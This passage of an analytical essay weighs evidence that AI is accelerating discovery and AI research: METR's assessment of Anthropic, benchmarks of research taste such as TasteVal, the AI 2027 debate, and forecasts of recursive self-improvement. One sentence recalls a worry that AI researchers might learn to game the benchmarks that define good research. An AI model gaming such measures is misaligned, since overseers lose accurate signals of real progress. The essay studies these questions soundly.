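AI gets credit for just over half of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL but for very little of it at Microsoft, where other causes may matter more or the credits may be incomplete. The new flaws are less serious on average. At cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number found.

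METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated too, but found this harder to measure. New combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Progress on problems that mathematicians had listed in advance is a better measure, because nobody chose those problems to suit AI. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three of them that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample.

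METR called this weak evidence, and a rough calculation supports that. Mathematicians resolved 13 of the problems on Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. They and AI systems then resolved three, one of them only in part, in about eight months. At the old rate, the chance of resolving three or more in that time would be about one in eight. But METR published before the Navier-Stokes and Riemann results. Both problems are on the Millennium list, and mathematicians had solved only one problem on that list in the previous 26 years, so the evidence for acceleration is now much stronger.

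METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series in optimization, which means making computer programs and algorithms work better. AI made five contributions to nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress. In CIFAR-10, a similar contest for recognizing images, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest. The chess program Stockfish has improved steadily for years, and its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

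This puzzled METR, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that they set new records on all five optimization problems they tried, at little cost. Selection bias could explain some of the difference. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on finding software flaws, that optimization may be harder for LLMs, or that AI companies may be hiding their best improvements. METR cannot distinguish between these explanations with its data.

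### Solving problems and asking questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, set a higher standard than Patel's in his essay *The Einstein AI Model* (2025), published a month before Patel's podcast. Wolf had been an excellent student and was disappointed to find himself a mediocre researcher. He thought LLMs were like excellent students, good at answering questions that already have answers. He believed great scientists ask what nobody else has thought to ask and doubt what everyone believes, so he wanted tests of whether a model could challenge what it had learned in training.

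Most of AI's results since then fit Wolf's distinction, because Riemann and Erdős asked their questions long before anyone built an LLM. But solving an old problem can require new concepts. As Williams recalls, Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Mathematicians will have to understand Alpöge's proof before they can say how much of either it contains.

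Wolf's standard would also exclude the discovery that Patel admired. Swanson's question, what would relieve migraine, was an old one, but he found an answer that researchers had overlooked. An AI could do the same without asking a question as original as Einstein's.

A direct test of Patel's version would give a model a large library and no particular problem to solve. Searching for software flaws is fairly close to this. Anthropic essentially asked its Mythos Preview model to find a security vulnerability in a program, according to instructions quoted by METR. A person chose the program and what kind of thing to look for, but the model had to find on its own which parts of the code did not fit together.

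## What discoveries say about automating AI research

Step 5 of the argument was that automating AI research needs the same missing ability as discovery, and step 6 was that the dates in *AI 2027* are therefore too early. Both steps come from an April 2025 exchange in which Daniel Kokotajlo said it would be "really gnarly" to train a model to make discoveries, and Patel answered that this might be a reason for longer timelines.

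Kokotajlo replied that the companies in the scenario don't jump straight to solving that problem, but keep improving their coding agents until coding is more or less solved. In the first half of 2027, they have excellent automated coders that still lack research taste and perhaps organizational skills. The companies then close those gaps faster than they otherwise would, because the agents do "all the grunt work". Alexander suggested thinking of the forecast as one for 2070 or 2100, except that the last 50 to 70 years happen during 2027 and 2028. He expected Patel to agree that someone would have solved the problem by 2100.

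This reply accepts step 5 and disputes step 6. It assumes that more research will supply the missing ability, and that faster coding makes research as a whole much faster. Patel doubted the second assumption. Friends at AI companies had told him that only 20 to 30 people in a core team find the advances in pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training. If companies were short of researchers, he argued, Google would move all its smartest people onto the problem. He thought the companies were more likely to be short of computing power.

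Kokotajlo agreed that adding researchers soon stops helping much. He said that by mid-2027 in the scenario, the two things that matter are the AI systems' research taste and their computing power for experiments. So if taste arrives late, the scenario is delayed by a few months and also loses a main source of speed in its later stages.

### Patel's change of mind

By November 2026 Patel was arguing much of Kokotajlo's case himself. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his essay he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

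He began with signs that AI was already speeding up AI research. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of users went from about $1,000 a day of coding agents to more than $7,000 over the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. (Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, which is not the same as how much they gain from it.)

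Patel thought AI's progress in mathematics, where results can be verified, had answered his old question, because the models now connect ideas from different fields and solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. He accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields, but the models had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

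The difference between mathematics and AI research matters for *AI 2027*. Mathematicians value a proof partly because it helps them understand things. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and Patel argued that they have needed little new theory to find them. If so, the skills that models lack in mathematics matter less in AI research, where the skills they do have are more useful.

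His example was the transformer, which was published in 2017 and is the design behind nearly all LLMs. By then many researchers had identified its main component, attention, as a way to carry information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

The example is a good one, but like the magnesium link, it looks obvious only in hindsight. In 2015 it was one of many combinations that researchers might have tried, so the important question is how much time and compute a system needs to test the others. Ideas in AI research are harder to test than those in mathematics but easier than those in medicine. A training run is quicker than a clinical trial, but it takes much more compute than checking a proof, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

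### Is there a sound measure of progress?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before an AI system can improve a score, someone has to define one that improves only when the system makes real progress. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building general AI.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gave two answers. One was that good measures exist. In pretraining, researchers can test how well a model predicts text held out of its training data, which is the ability pretraining is meant to improve. He also suggested measures that do not depend on any particular method, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

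His other answer was that improvements in learning methods tend to be general. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, then found that it worked for many other tasks. Methods for training reasoning models, developed on school mathematics and simple coding, also worked in other fields. An imperfect measure may therefore be enough to find a method that helps in many fields.

Patel also addressed the training data, which Wu said he had left to AI. He described a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The improvements in data came mostly from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

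I would concede Patel's point about pretraining but not the rest. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave well.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer for that stage. Patel had raised a version of Wu's objection in 2025, when he warned that AI researchers might learn to game whatever benchmark defined good research. Kokotajlo replied that much of the evidence they would need is inside the data center, in measurements of whether new methods work.

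### Measurements of the speedup

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

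The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

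Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's later doubling may instead be the same one-off gain, a year late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) somewhat supports this explanation, since it found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The evidence for the doubling therefore seems stronger than the evidence for how much AI contributed to it.

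If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
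2. Algorithms depend on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in algorithms is the square root of the speedup in work, so the work must go 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace, the speedup in work must by now be higher still, perhaps about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The second step relies on a simple economic model, so the close match may be luck. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* improves algorithms 5 times as fast, about twice Cotra's range of 2 to 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that this puts reality several months ahead of the scenario.

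Research taste is harder to measure than speed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of it by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. There are eight tasks, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, also directed the same coding model, and the best human attempt serves as the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

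Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent gains are mostly in reaching a good result sooner. The tasks came with a fixed problem and quick, easy checks, so the benchmark does not test the ability to choose what to work on.

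A third piece of evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 models, which OpenAI published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

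The figures do not show how much of this is due to AI. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The company may have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing.

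### Where AI researchers still fall short

METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Tests of how well models judge and propose research ideas suggest similar limits.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computing went on to write. The proposals matched the human papers much less closely than those papers matched one another. The models were better at finding a field's general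 directions than at turning them into concrete approaches.

Both tests use human preferences as the standard, so a model with unusual but better ideas would score badly. TasteVal instead scores what the experiments achieve, and models do best on it. This could be because the other two tests underrate them, or because models do well only when someone else has chosen the problem.

### How research can speed up without being automated

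These results are compatible, because AI can do most of the work in research without being able to do all of it. Suppose a researcher spends nine hours in ten coding, running experiments and analyzing results, and the tenth deciding what to try. If AI did the first nine hours' work instantly but none of the deciding, the researcher would get ten times as much done. Better coding agents could not increase that, but if AI also halved the time spent deciding, the researcher would get 20 times as much done.

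In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that even a model that writes far more code than a person does not make that person 100 times as productive. He said the model's weaker judgment holds the work back. For example, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

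Anthropic nevertheless argues, as The Decoder reports, that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between is incremental work that Claude already handles well. The invented example suggests that this is right up to a point. Without taste, the speedup can become large, but people still limit how large.

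Step 5 is therefore true of complete automation but not of a large speedup. That weakens step 6, because Kokotajlo relied on a large speedup to supply the missing taste.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo has since moved his earlier again. In Patel's November 2026 debate, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. The team's published model predicted a slower pace. Jaffe and Sherburn report that its median date for superintelligence was mid-2030, and that putting TasteVal's trend into it brings the date forward to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution, and it assumes that the trend continues and applies to research inside the leading companies.

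Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. His forecast is later than Kokotajlo's, but much closer to it than Patel's view in early 2026 was.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about what would happen if AI systems had a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably still find improvements fast enough for progress to accelerate a great deal. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect ten years of progress in six months. METR's assessment cannot settle this, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing while its progress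 sped up.
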